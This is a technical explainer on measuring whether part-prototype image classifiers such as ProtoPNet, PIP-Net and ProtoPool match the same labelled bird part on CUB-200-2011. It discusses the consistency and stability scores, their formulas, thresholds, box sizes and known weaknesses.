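# Measuring whether part prototypes keep to the same bird part: consistency, stability and purity scores on CUB-200-2011

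## What are part-prototype networks, and what do bird part labels record?

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that scores classes by how strongly regions of an image match a set of prototypes. A prototype is a vector, or list of numbers, that the network learns in training. Its designers mean it to stand for one part of an object, such as the head of one bird species or the wing of another. While an ordinary deep network returns only a species name, a part-prototype network also returns the regions of the photograph that matched and, for each region, a picture of what it matched, so a person can read the prediction as a list of comparisons.

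Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, the model that later part-prototype networks followed, in *This Looks Like That*. They trained it on photographs of birds and cars. The bird photographs come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset in which people also marked the locations of fifteen parts by hand, including the beak and tail. These labels make it possible to test whether a prototype meant to represent a head matches heads in the photographs.

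### One photograph through ProtoPNet

One of the examples that Chen and colleagues work through is a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow. They crop it to the bird, resize it to 224 by 224 pixels, and pass it through the backbone, a convolutional network such as ResNet34 that has already been trained to classify ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. Two small extra layers then turn the backbone's output into a feature map, which is a 7 by 7 grid of positions, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers (they tried all three lengths). Each of the 49 positions corresponds roughly to a patch of the photograph, and a later section examines how close that correspondence is.

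A prototype **p** is a vector of the same length as the vector **z** at any one position. The network measures the squared distance between the two and turns it into a similarity:

$$\text{sim}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{p}) = \log \frac{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2 + 1}{\|\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{p}\|^2 + \varepsilon}$$

Here ε is a small constant that keeps the fraction finite. The similarity is close to 0 when the vectors are far apart, because the fraction is then close to 1, and it reaches its maximum of log(1/ε) when they are identical. Computing the similarity at all 49 positions gives a 7 by 7 grid, the prototype's activation map. The network keeps only the largest value in the map, which is the prototype's activation for the image.

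In the sparrow picture, a head prototype from the clay-colored sparrow's own set has an activation of 3.954, with its maximum in the upper right. A head prototype from Brewer's sparrow, a similar species, reaches only 1.447. Inverting the formula and ignoring ε gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

The last step is a weighted sum. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, so 2,000 on CUB, and the score for class *k* is

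$$\text{score}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{2000} w_{k,j}\, g_j$$

where *g<sub>j</sub>* is the activation of prototype *j*. Training starts with a weight of 1 between a prototype and its own class and −0.5 between it and every other class. A final stage pushes the off-class weights towards zero. The 3.954 therefore counts towards "clay-colored sparrow", the 1.447 counts towards "Brewer's sparrow", and the class with the largest total wins.

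Taking the maximum discards the location of the match, so a match in the upper right corner counts as much as an equally good match in the lower left. No step of the calculation uses the name of a body part.

### How a prototype gets its picture

Training uses species labels but no part labels. The first stage adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, using a loss that adds two terms to the usual classification error. The cluster cost is low when every training image has at least one position close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation cost is low when every position in the image is far from the prototypes of other classes.

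The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from any training image of its class. Each prototype is then the feature vector of one position in one training photograph, so Chen and colleagues can show it as a picture. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the photograph and cut out the smallest rectangle that encloses the top 5% of the map's values. After projection, they adjust only the weights of the final sum.

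With a ResNet34 backbone and cropped images, ProtoPNet classified 79.2% of test birds correctly, slightly below the 82.3% that the same backbone reached without prototypes.

### Five variations

Five later models recur throughout the measurements. The most useful way to sort them is by whether each prototype belongs to one class or is shared by several. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, also use this distinction to choose which models to compare.

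Two of the five keep class-specific prototypes, as in ProtoPNet. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proposed TesNet, which trains the ten prototypes of a class to be orthogonal (to point in unrelated directions, so that they don't duplicate one another) and pushes the sets of different classes apart. It measures similarity by an inner product instead of a distance. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) introduced prototypes made of several pieces each, arranged in a 2 by 2 or 3 by 3 grid. The pieces shift relative to one another from image to image to allow for changes of pose.

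The other three models share prototypes between classes:

- **ProtoTree.** Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, placed one prototype at each branching point of a decision tree, where its presence or absence steers the image to one side or the other. A tree for CUB needs about 200 prototypes, and species share whichever ones lie on their common path.
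- **ProtoPool.** Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, gave all 200 species a common pool of 202 prototypes. Each class has up to ten slots, and training decides which prototype fills each slot. The activation is the maximum of the map minus its average, which favours prototypes that match a small area.
- **PIP-Net.** Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, in *PIP-Net*, dropped the learned vector altogether. Each channel of the feature map (one number per position) serves directly as the activation map of one prototype, and several classes can draw on it. Before the network sees any species labels, a round of training teaches it to assign two altered copies of the same image patch to the same prototype.

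The term "prototype" applies only loosely to PIP-Net, which has no prototype vector to compare with anything. Like the other networks, though, it has an activation map with a maximum, and the part measurements need only these. Its grid is finer than theirs, at 26 by 26 or 28 by 28 positions depending on the backbone.

Prototypes shared between classes are harder to test. The obvious images for checking a class-specific prototype are the photographs of its own species, but a shared prototype has several candidate sets of images, or none.

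### The claim under test

To explain how their network recognises a red-bellied woodpecker, Chen and colleagues show one prototype matching the bird's head with an activation of 6.499 and another matching its wing with 4.392. A reader would conclude that the network has a head detector and a wing detector for this species, but this is true only if the head prototype also matches the head in other photographs of red-bellied woodpeckers. In *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) say the basic design principle of part-prototype networks is that each prototype corresponds to one specific object part, but they point out that nothing guarantees this.

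This is because the cluster cost requires only one close position per image, which can be anywhere on the bird. The cost is just as low if a prototype is close to the wing in half of the photographs and the belly in the other half. The PIP-Net paper illustrates this with a toy problem in which some cartoon pictures contain a sun, some contain a dog, and the class is "sun or dog". A classifier can do perfectly well with a single prototype that responds to both, although no person would call a sun and a dog the same thing.

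The separation cost can also discourage a prototype from matching the same part across species. Huang and colleagues give the example of a chipping sparrow prototype that tends to match the wing. The field sparrow has almost the same wing, so training penalises the prototype for matching it in field sparrow images.

The original work offered mostly pictures as evidence. Chen and colleagues show the closest image patches for three prototypes, which correspond to the heads of black-footed albatrosses, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers and the feet of a gull. They add that a prototype's closest patches generally share one meaning, except for some prototypes that respond to background and can be pruned. They chose not to measure this because Broden, the labelled dataset that researchers then used for such measurements, covers scenes and general objects and might lack the concepts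 that matter for telling bird species apart. That was reasonable at the time, but it meant that the evidence for the claim came from only three of the 2,000 prototypes.

Huang and colleagues show two prototypes for the yellow-billed cuckoo. One stays on the head from photograph to photograph, while the other moves between wing, belly and feet. An author who showed only one of them could mislead readers into thinking the model was excellent or hopeless.

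Showing all 2,000 prototype pictures would not establish whether each prototype keeps to the same bird part either. Projection makes each prototype match its source patch exactly, so the picture shows where the prototype came from but not where the maximum falls on a new photograph. Checking that requires locating the maximum in many test images and comparing it with the locations of the bird's parts. People could compare them by eye, but Huang and colleagues object that this is laborious and subjective. They use existing part labels instead.

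### What CUB contains

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, collected photographs of 200 bird species from the photo-sharing site Flickr and had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, filter out bad ones. The dataset has 11,788 photographs, with 60 for most species. The standard split puts 5,994 in the training set and 5,794 in the test set, which leaves about 29 new photographs per species for checking any class-specific prototype.

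Each photograph comes with a species label, a bounding box around the bird, answers about 312 visual attributes (belly colour, for instance) and the locations of 15 parts. Most prototype work crops the image to the bounding box. Cropping makes the task easier. With a VGG19 backbone, Chen and colleagues got 78.0% accuracy on cropped images and 72.7% on full ones. Cropping also removes much of the background that a prototype might otherwise match, so part scores from cropped and uncropped images are not directly comparable.

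Caltech warns on the dataset's page that some CUB photographs also appear in ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet may have been trained on some of the test photographs.

### What a part label records

The 15 labelled parts are:

| Region | Labels |
| --- | --- |
| Head and neck | beak, crown, forehead, left eye, right eye, nape, throat |
| Trunk | back, breast, belly |
| Limbs and tail | left wing, right wing, left leg, right leg, tail |

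Each label consists of one point, in pixel coordinates, and a flag marking whether the part is visible in the photograph. Five workers clicked on each part in each image, and Wah and colleagues took the median of the five locations. The median reduces the effect of one careless click, but the labels still have errors and gaps.

Each part label is a single point, so it doesn't show how far the part extends. The wing of a perched bird may cover a third of the cropped picture, but the dataset marks only one spot on it, and a prototype's response at the wing tip can be far from that spot. Seven of the fifteen points are close together on the head, so a moderately sized region placed over an eye is likely to include the crown, forehead or beak as well. Both problems affect any score based on which points lie near a prototype's maximum.

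The labels also record position, not appearance. The closest patches to the golden-winged warbler prototype are all yellow wing stripes, but the part labels can only be used to check that it keeps to the wing. And they cover only the bird. The ProtoTree paper shows a tree that separates the gray catbird from the black tern by the presence of a green leaf, since the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them. Even if such a prototype always responds to leaves, no CUB part label corresponds to it.

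The part labels are useful here because the networks never train on them. Chen and colleagues' network and the five later models train on species labels alone. If a prototype keeps landing near the same labelled point across photographs of its species, it is not because the prototype was fitted to that point.

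## When does a prototype count as keeping to one part across images?

A prototype counts as keeping to one part if its matches fall close enough to that part's labelled point in enough photographs. Huang and colleagues set the limits at a square of 72 by 72 pixels and a frequency of 80%. A network's consistency score is the percentage of its prototypes that meet this standard. *OPAL* (2026), which introduces a newer prototype classifier, follows the same procedure, but only on CUB because the other four datasets in its experiments have no part labels.

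### From activation map to part vector

The calculation starts with one prototype and one test photograph, cropped to the bird. Huang and colleagues enlarge the prototype's activation map, usually 7 by 7, to the size of the photograph, find its highest value, and centre the measuring box there. They then check which labelled points lie inside the box.

Suppose the highest value is in the second row and fifth column of the grid. Each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, so the enlarged map peaks about 144 pixels from the left edge and 48 from the top. The box runs from 108 to 180 horizontally and from 12 to 84 vertically. A crown labelled at (150, 40) is inside the box and gets a 1, while a belly labelled at (110, 150) is outside and gets a 0. Doing the same for the other thirteen parts gives the part vector, a list of fifteen zeros and ones written *o<sub>j</sub>(x)*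 for prototype *j* and image *x*.

Every photograph produces a box, however weakly the prototype matches anything in the image, because every activation map has a highest value.

The box has the same size in every image, so a network gains no advantage from diffuse activation maps. Such a network would have an advantage if the score used the rectangles that ProtoPNet shows its users, because diffuse maps produce larger rectangles with more labelled points inside.

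### From part vectors to a score

Let *I<sub>c(j)</sub>* be the test images of the prototype's own class, about 29 for a typical species. For each part *i*, Huang and colleagues average the part vectors over these images:

$$a_{j,i} = \frac{1}{|I_{c(j)}|}\sum_{x \in I_{c(j)}} o_{j,i}(x)$$

The result is the share of the photographs in which part *i* is inside the box. A prototype has fifteen such shares, and it counts as consistent if the largest is at least 0.8. The consistency score is the fraction of all *M* prototypes that pass:

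$$S_{\text{con}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\left[\max_i a_{j,i} \geq 0.8\right]$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

Of the two yellow-billed cuckoo prototypes described earlier, the one that stays on the head has a largest share of 0.97, which 28 out of 29 photographs would give. For the one that moves between wing, belly and feet, Huang and colleagues give 0.33 in the figure's caption and 0.13 in the text. They don't explain the difference, which may be a typing error. Either value is far too low for the prototype to count as consistent.

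The supplement to Huang and colleagues' paper adds two prototypes from the network they propose, both for the CUB class Sayornis (the phoebes). One corresponds to the head, with a largest share of 1.00, and the other to the feet, with 0.93. They show every photograph of the class to rule out cherry-picking. CUB has no "head" or "feet" label, so the 1.00 must be for a specific point on the head, such as the crown or the beak, and "head" is a person's description of what the boxes have in common.

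### Two ways to divide

The formula for *a<sub>j,i</sub>* above comes from the main text of the paper, where the denominator is the number of test images in the class. In the supplement, Huang and colleagues divide differently. Some parts are hidden in some photographs, so they calculate each part's share only over the images in which that part is visible:

$$a_{j,i} = \frac{\sum_{x \in I_{c(j)}} o_{j,i}(x)}{\sum_{x \in I_{c(j)}} u_i(x)}$$

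Here *u<sub>i</sub>(x)* is 1 if part *i* is visible in image *x* and 0 otherwise. They call this the final version, so their published scores presumably use it.

Suppose a species has 29 test photographs, the crown is visible in 28 of them, and no other part has a larger share. If the crown is inside a prototype's box in 23 photographs, its share is 23/28 = 0.82 and the prototype passes. With 22 photographs the share is 0.79 and it fails. The main text's formula divides by all 29 photographs, so 23 would give a share of only 0.79 and the prototype would need 24 to pass. Someone who reimplements the score from the main text alone would therefore reject some prototypes that pass under the supplement's formula. The reverse can't happen, because the number of images in which a part is visible is never larger than the total number of images.

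The correction is reasonable, because the main text's formula penalises a prototype when its part is hidden. No prototype can reach 0.8 on a part that is hidden in more than a fifth of the photographs. If branches or the bird's pose hide the belly in 7 of 29 photographs, a prototype that lands on the belly whenever it is visible scores 22/29 = 0.76 and fails.

But dividing by only the images in which a part is visible makes the test too easy to pass on rarely visible parts. If a part is visible in only two photographs and falls inside the box in both, its share is 1.00 and the prototype passes, wherever its boxes are in the other 27. The last column of the table below gives the chance that a prototype passes on a given part if its box contains that part only half the time, treating the photographs as independent.

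| Photographs in which the part is visible | Hits needed to pass | Chance of passing at a true rate of 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 10 | 8 | 5.5% |
| 28 | 23 | 0.05% |

A prototype that misses a part half the time has almost no chance of passing on a part that is visible in 28 photographs, and one chance in four on a part visible in two. Since the score uses the largest of the fifteen shares, one rare part is enough. The likeliest candidates are the eye, wing or leg on the far side of the bird, in species that people usually photograph from the same side. Huang and colleagues mention no minimum number of visible images, and they don't report which part each prototype passed on, so the number of prototypes that pass this way is unknown. (A part that is visible in no test image of a class gives 0/0, which an implementation has to handle somehow.)

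### Left and right

CUB has separate labels for the left and right eye, wing and leg. These cause problems for both formulas because a bird in profile shows only one side. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023), in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, merge each pair into a single part, reducing the fifteen parts to twelve. They argue that a left wing and a right wing are the same kind of object, and that training includes mirrored copies of the photographs, in which left looks like right. Such training encourages a network to treat the two alike.

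As a simplified example of the effect, suppose that 14 photographs of a species show only the left wing and the other 15 show only the right wing. One prototype lands on the visible wing in every photograph. A second lands on the wing in the 14 left-side photographs and somewhere else in the other 15, and no other part falls inside its box often enough to affect the result.

| Way of counting | Lands on every visible wing | Lands on left wings only |
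| --- | --- | --- |
| All test images, left and right separate | 0.52, fails | 0.48, fails |
| Visible images, left and right separate | 1.00, passes | 1.00, passes |
| Visible images, left and right merged | 1.00, passes | 0.48, fails |

Only the merged count distinguishes the two. The supplement's version passes a prototype that misses the wing in more than half of the photographs, because it leaves all 15 right-side photographs out of the denominator for the left wing.

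Carmichael and colleagues also treat a part as invisible if their preprocessing has cut it out of the original photograph. Their description in words is a better guide to reproducing their numbers than the printed formula, which adds up the hits without dividing by the number of images, so a single hit would be enough for a prototype to pass.

### The 0.8 threshold

The crown example showed that one photograph can decide whether a prototype passes. With about 29 photographs per species, many prototypes pass or fail by luck. Suppose a part is visible in 28 test photographs, again treated as independent draws, so that the prototype needs at least 23 hits to pass. If the part's long-run rate of falling inside the box is 80%, the chance of passing is 50%. At a rate of 75% the chance is 26%, and at 85% it is 76%. One prototype can therefore easily pass while another of nearly equal quality fails,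 and a second set of photographs could reverse both results.

These accidents partly cancel out across 2,000 prototypes, so the score of a whole network is steadier than the result for any one prototype. The threshold still distorts comparisons between networks. A network in which every prototype has a largest share of 0.79 gets a consistency score of 0, while one in which half the prototypes have 0.82 and half have 0.30 gets 50, though most people would prefer to read the first network's explanations.

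Carmichael and colleagues call the 0.8 threshold arbitrary and argue for replacing it with what they call a soft score, the average of all the prototypes' largest shares. In the example above, the soft scores are 0.79 and 0.56, which reverses the order of the networks. If a prototype's largest share rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the soft score rises but the original score stays the same.

Most of the soft scores they computed fell between 0.6 and 0.8. They don't say outright whether these scores belong to single prototypes or to whole networks. Whole networks seem more likely, because in several of their networks more than half of the prototypes reach 0.8, which would be impossible if most of the individual values were lower. If so, the networks' soft scores look fairly similar, while the thresholded scores in the same paper run from about 25 to 70. Much of the difference in thresholded scores may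 then come from how many prototypes fall just above or just below the threshold.

The soft score also has a weakness, which is that very different sets of prototypes can get the same value. A score of 0.7 could mean that every prototype lands on its most common part in 70% of images, or that half of them always do and the other half do in only 40%. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular explanation, and the thresholded score at least gives the share of prototypes that meet a definite standard. Publishing the distribution of each prototype's largest share alongside either score would fix this and let readers apply their own threshold.

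### The size of the box

The measuring box is 72 × 72 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, so it covers about 10% of the image's area but 32% of its width. Because the image is cropped around the bird, the box spans about a third of the bird's extent in each direction.

A part counts as inside the box when its labelled point is within 36 pixels of the peak, both horizontally and vertically. Neighbouring grid positions are 32 pixels apart, so between four and nine of the 49 positions count as a hit for a labelled point away from the edges of the image. Peaks in two photographs can both count even if their positions relative to the same labelled point differ by up to 72 pixels, so the score can't detect movement within that range.

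This tolerance helps a prototype more in some places on the bird than in others. A box centred on the head often contains several of the seven head and neck labels, which makes passing easier because only one of the seven needs to reach 0.8. It also hides inconsistency, since a prototype that matches a stripe on the crown in half the photographs and a patch on the throat in the other half can still have an eye inside the box every time and so pass as a prototype for the eye.

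Having seven labels can, in principle, greatly increase a prototype's chance of passing. A prototype with a true rate of 75% on one part has a 26% chance of passing, as calculated above. If it had the same rate on seven parts, and each fell inside the box independently of the others, its chance of passing on at least one would be about 88%. Real head labels tend to fall inside or outside the box together, so the actual gain is smaller, but it always favours the head.

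A wing, by contrast, has only one labelled point for a large surface. *Aligned to the Object, not to the Image* (2018), which describes a system for predicting the CUB points, notes that this isn't always appropriate. A prototype that matches the wing tip in every photograph may fail because it is more than 36 pixels from the labelled point in most of them, even though it keeps to its part as reliably as a head prototype that passes. A network can therefore raise its score by moving prototypes to the head, and a later section returns to a model whose prototypes are all there.

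Boxes near the edge of the image can also extend past it. The centre of a corner cell is about 16 pixels from each of two edges, so nearly half of a box centred there lies outside the image. In a tight crop, the tip of the beak and the end of the tail are usually close to an edge, so prototypes for these parts get a smaller effective box than prototypes for the belly.

Huang and colleagues don't justify the 72-pixel box size. In their supplement, they report how two settings of their training loss affect the consistency score, but they don't vary the box size or the threshold, so it is unclear whether a box of 48 or 96 pixels would rank the same networks in the same order. Carmichael and colleagues call the 72-pixel box arbitrary and object that it is the same for every network, regardless of the size of the region the network actually uses. To compare their own model with published scores,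 they had to replace its usual regions with boxes of this size. They still consider the score useful for comparisons because anyone can reproduce it.

The 72-pixel box also covers a different share of the bird in different papers. Carmichael and colleagues don't crop the photographs to the bird. If a bird fills half the width and half the height of an uncropped picture, the box spans 64% of the bird in each direction, twice as much as in a crop. Finding the bird is harder in an uncropped picture, but once a peak is on the bird, a labelled point is more likely to be inside the box. These effects work in opposite directions, and we can't separate them using the published scores.

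### Replacing the box

Schlinge and colleagues drop both the fixed box and the threshold. They trace a prototype's similarity back through the network to individual pixels and draw a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest relevance. This ties the box to what the network responded to, but it again favors diffuse responses, because scattered pixels produce a large box. They also consider only the five most strongly activated prototypes in each image, reasoning that users see only a few.

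Schlinge and colleagues also combine the parts differently. They average the part percentages, whereas Huang and colleagues take the largest. If each percentage is the share of images with that part in the box, a prototype whose box always contains the beak and nothing else would score only 1/15, or about 0.07, under the averaging method. A prototype with a huge box around the entire bird would score close to 1. The two papers' scores are therefore not comparable, although both are called consistency.

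Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025), in *Tell me why*, trace the problem to CUB's point labels, which mean that a part's extent has to be approximated with a fixed-size box. They describe the box as surrounding the labelled point instead of the peak, but this doesn't change the result, because both versions check whether the point and the peak are within 36 pixels of each other. They propose computing the consistency score on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds with precise annotations for five parts (beak, eye, foot, tail and wing). This removes the guesswork about where a part ends, but it tests the networks on artificial birds.

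### Prototypes that belong to no single class

The formulas above assume that each prototype belongs to one class. ProtoTree and ProtoPool share prototypes between species, so Huang and colleagues choose the test images for each prototype differently. For ProtoTree, they use the 30 images that activate the prototype most strongly, because a CUB species has about 30 test images. For ProtoPool, they use images from the class with the highest assignment score for the prototype after training.

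These substitutes make the comparison with ProtoPNet uneven. A ProtoPNet prototype is tested on every test photograph of its species, including those where it matches poorly. A ProtoTree prototype is tested only on its 30 best matches, which should be easier. However, those 30 images can come from several species, and a part may look different from one species to the next, making it harder to match. Prototype purity, covered in a later section, also relies on the best matches.

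For ProtoPool, the substitute leaves out most of the species a prototype is assigned to, because a typical prototype in the common pool is shared by several. A prototype that lands on the wing in the species that Huang and colleagues test and on the tail in the others still counts as consistent. Testing it on every species it is assigned to would better test the claim that a shared prototype stands for one part.

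### What would a meaningless prototype score?

A score is easier to interpret when readers know what a network would get without having learned anything about parts. Huang and colleagues give no such baseline, either for an untrained network or for boxes at random positions, and no later paper appears to have published one. The closest substitute is their graph of ProtoPNet's consistency score during training with three backbones. The score rises during training, which suggests that it depends on something the network learns. But they calculated it after each epoch (one full pass through the training images), so the graph doesn't show the score before training.

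Randomly placed boxes would be a very weak baseline for the thresholded score. Such a box contains any given point about 10% of the time, so the chance of 23 hits in 28 photographs is practically zero.

A box fixed at the centre of each picture would be a harder baseline to beat. The photographs are cropped around the bird, so the middle third usually falls on its body, and for some species the label for the belly, breast or back may be inside the central box in more than 80% of the photographs. A prototype whose activation always peaked in the centre would then pass without recognising anything. Calculating this baseline requires the CUB labels but no network.

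Another useful comparison would keep the pretrained backbone but skip prototype training, using feature vectors from random positions in the training photographs as prototypes. A backbone trained on ImageNet may already produce similar vectors for the heads of similar birds. In that case, part of a high consistency score would come from the backbone rather than from prototype training.

Baselines matter even more for the soft score, because random boxes score well above zero. With boxes placed at random in 28 photographs, the average share for any one part is 0.1, but the largest of the fifteen shares would be about 0.2 if the parts varied independently. The wandering cuckoo prototype, at 0.13 or 0.33, is therefore close to what random placement would give.

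## When does a prototype count as stable under perturbation?

A prototype counts as stable in a photograph if its measuring box contains exactly the same labelled parts before and after noise alters the pixels. The stability score is the average share of test photographs in which this happens. It compares each photograph with a noisy copy in which the bird's parts haven't moved, whereas the consistency score compares different birds.

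### The worry behind the score

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argued in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the network gives two image patches a high similarity exactly when a person finds them similar. They challenged each half of that condition with one experiment on ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

The first experiment, called Head on Stomach, searches for image patches that the network scores as similar but a person would not. It starts with a correctly classified photograph and a prototype that matches a sensible place, such as the head. An algorithm then adjusts the pixels over 40 rounds to raise the prototype's similarity at another position and lower it at the original one. Each pixel value can change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. In one example, a head prototype ends up matching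 the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still classifies the species correctly.

To measure how often this works, Hoffmann and colleagues attacked the five most strongly activated prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They counted a photograph as a success if at least one of the five moved to the target position. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of photographs with a ResNet-18 backbone and on 93.0% with ResNet-34. The share of prototypes that can be moved may be much lower, because if each attempt worked independently 41% of the time, 93% of photographs would still have at least one success.

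Deliberately crafted noise fools neural networks in general, and in the same experiments, noise aimed at the species prediction cut the accuracy of both networks to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues accept that this weakness is well known, but say that applying it to the explanation is new. The prediction can stay correct while the explanation becomes nonsense, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the explanation is sound. Training on adversarial noise reduced the attack's success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

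In a second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random and compressed their photographs as JPEG files at 20% quality before training. This could happen by accident in a dataset with several sources. They compared compressed test photographs with the uncompressed originals, which look almost the same to a person. On the originals, the similarity of the strongest prototype dropped sharply, and the prototypes that had ranked highest often no longer did. With ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 80.2% on a test set compressed in the same way to 44.8% on the original files. The network had evidently learned to use compression marks to identify species, which a person couldn't have guessed from pictures of bird parts.

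This problem could be reduced with less loss of accuracy. A ResNet-18 network trained with randomly compressed photographs of all species reached 76.3% accuracy on the original test files, about the same as an ordinary ProtoPNet. The similarities also became less erratic, although the effect didn't disappear.

### The formula

Huang and colleagues turned this worry into a score that uses the same part vectors *o<sub>j</sub>(x)* as the consistency score. With ξ for the noise, the stability score is

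$$S_{\text{sta}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{1}{|I_{c(j)}|}\sum_{x \in I_{c(j)}} \mathbb{1}\left[o_j(x) = o_j(x+\xi)\right]$$

Each prototype's score is the share of its class's test photographs in which the two part vectors are identical, and the stability score is the average over all *M* prototypes. It has no threshold like the 0.8 in the consistency score, so a small change in a prototype's behaviour changes the stability score only slightly.

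The noise is Gaussian with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.2, drawn from the same distribution for every network. Its effect depends heavily on the pixel scale, which neither the paper nor its supplement gives. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels out of 255, which makes the picture obviously grainy. But networks pretrained on ImageNet usually receive normalised images, in which each colour channel has been divided by its standard deviation of about 0.225. Noise added after that step would have a standard deviation of only about 11 brightness levels. A comparison of a new network with the published scores should use the scale from the released code and state it.

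The score depends on where a prototype's activation peaks, so if noise cuts a prototype's similarity from 4 to 1 but leaves the peak in place, the prototype still counts as perfectly stable. Hoffmann and colleagues mainly found changes in strength in their JPEG experiment, which this score would miss. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, describe a perfectly stable prototype as one whose activation doesn't change under noise, which would be a stricter test than the formula they cite.

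Huang and colleagues' formula also includes photographs in which the noise changes the predicted species. A changed explanation may be accurate in these cases, because the network has made a different prediction. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) defines stability as getting the same explanation for a slightly perturbed image, given that the model makes the same classification.

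### What exact equality implies

The part vector can change only if the peak moves, and any change then depends on which labelled points are nearby.

In the earlier example, the box runs from 108 to 180 pixels horizontally and from 12 to 84 vertically, with the crown at (150, 40). Suppose an eye is also inside, at (130, 55). If noise moves the peak one grid cell to the right, the box runs from 140 to 212 horizontally. The crown is still inside but the eye isn't, so the part vectors differ and the photograph counts as a failure, even though a person would say that both boxes show the head.

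Such failures should be common on the head, where the labelled points are crowded, and less common on a wing. When a box moves sideways by one 32-pixel cell, it loses a strip 32 pixels wide and gains another on the opposite side. Together the strips cover 89% of the box's area, and one labelled point in either is enough for a failure. Most one-cell moves on the head will therefore probably fail. Crowded labels make it harder for a prototype to get a high stability score, although they help it pass the consistency test.

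The opposite error occurs when the box contains no labelled point. Its part vector is then fifteen zeros, and if the box is also empty after noise is added, the vectors are equal and the formula counts a success. A prototype that matches the sky is therefore scored as fully stable, even if the noise moves its peak from one corner of the picture to another. Carmichael and colleagues note that prototypes are known to learn oceans, tree branches and human hands, none of which have labels in CUB. Huang and colleagues don't report how many of their successes came from empty boxes. Leaving these cases out, or publishing their share, would fix the problem.

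The following invented prototypes show how the two scores can disagree. Each has 29 test photographs with every part visible.

| Behaviour of the prototype | Largest share | Consistent? | Stability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the wing in 15 photographs and the belly in 14, unmoved by noise | 0.52 | No | 1.00 |
| On the sky in every photograph, before and after noise | 0 | No | 1.00 |
| On the crown in every photograph, but noise pushes an eye out of the box in 20 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.31 |
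| On the crown in every photograph, but noise moves the box to the tail in 20 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.31 |

The last two prototypes get identical scores, but only the second has the fault that Hoffmann and colleagues worried about. Checking only whether each prototype's most common part stays in the box, rather than all fifteen parts, would distinguish them.

A network that always peaked at the centre of the picture would have a stability score of 100. So a high stability score means little unless the consistency score is also high.

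Real networks also differ in which score they do well on. In *OPAL*'s CUB comparison, PIP-Net scores 49.8 for consistency and 89.7 for stability. LucidPPN, a 2025 model trained using automatically generated part masks, scores higher on consistency (71.2) but lower on stability (66.3). ProtoPShare, which merges similar prototypes from different classes, scores only 9.9 for consistency but 58.8 for stability, slightly more than ProtoPNet. On the computer-generated FunnyBirds pictures, Turbé and colleagues report a stability of 0.99 and a consistency of 0.65 for their own network, ProtoFM.

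PIP-Net's high stability has at least two plausible causes. The first is its training on pairs of altered copies, which rewards something close to what the score measures. The second, which is unrelated to how well the network recognises bird parts, is its finer grid. The cells are about 8 pixels wide instead of 32, so when the peak shifts to a neighbouring cell, the box barely moves and fewer labelled points cross its edge.

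### Two variants of the score

Huang and colleagues tried two other versions of the stability score in their supplement. The first ignores the part labels. It divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and counts a success if the result is at least 0.8.

This is a strict requirement. Two 72-pixel boxes that differ by *d* pixels in one direction have an overlap of (72 − *d*)/(72 + *d*), which is at least 0.8 only if *d* is at most 8. A move of one cell on a 7 by 7 grid reduces the overlap to 0.38, so in practice this variant measures how often the peak stays in the same cell. A jump from one empty region to another doesn't count as stable, and a label near the edge of a box doesn't lower the score.

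The second variant keeps the part vectors but replaces the random noise with an attack. The attack changes the pixels step by step to lower the ten highest values in the prototype's activation map and raise the ten lowest, which tends to reverse the map. Huang and colleagues only try to move the match away from its original location, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues chose where it should go.

They report all three versions for networks with a ResNet34 backbone on CUB:

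| Network | Original score | Box overlap of at least 0.8 | Adversarial noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoTree | 21.6 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ProtoPNet | 53.8 | 35.1 | 26.2 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 57.0 | 41.4 | 36.5 |
| ProtoPool | 57.6 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
| TesNet | 65.4 | 56.7 | 53.1 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 72.1 | 70.4 | 60.8 |

Huang and colleagues call the overlap results "highly consistent" with the original ones, and the adversarial results consistent overall. This is true of the ranking, which changes only in the overlap version, where Deformable ProtoPNet overtakes ProtoPool. The two were only 0.6 points apart in the original results.

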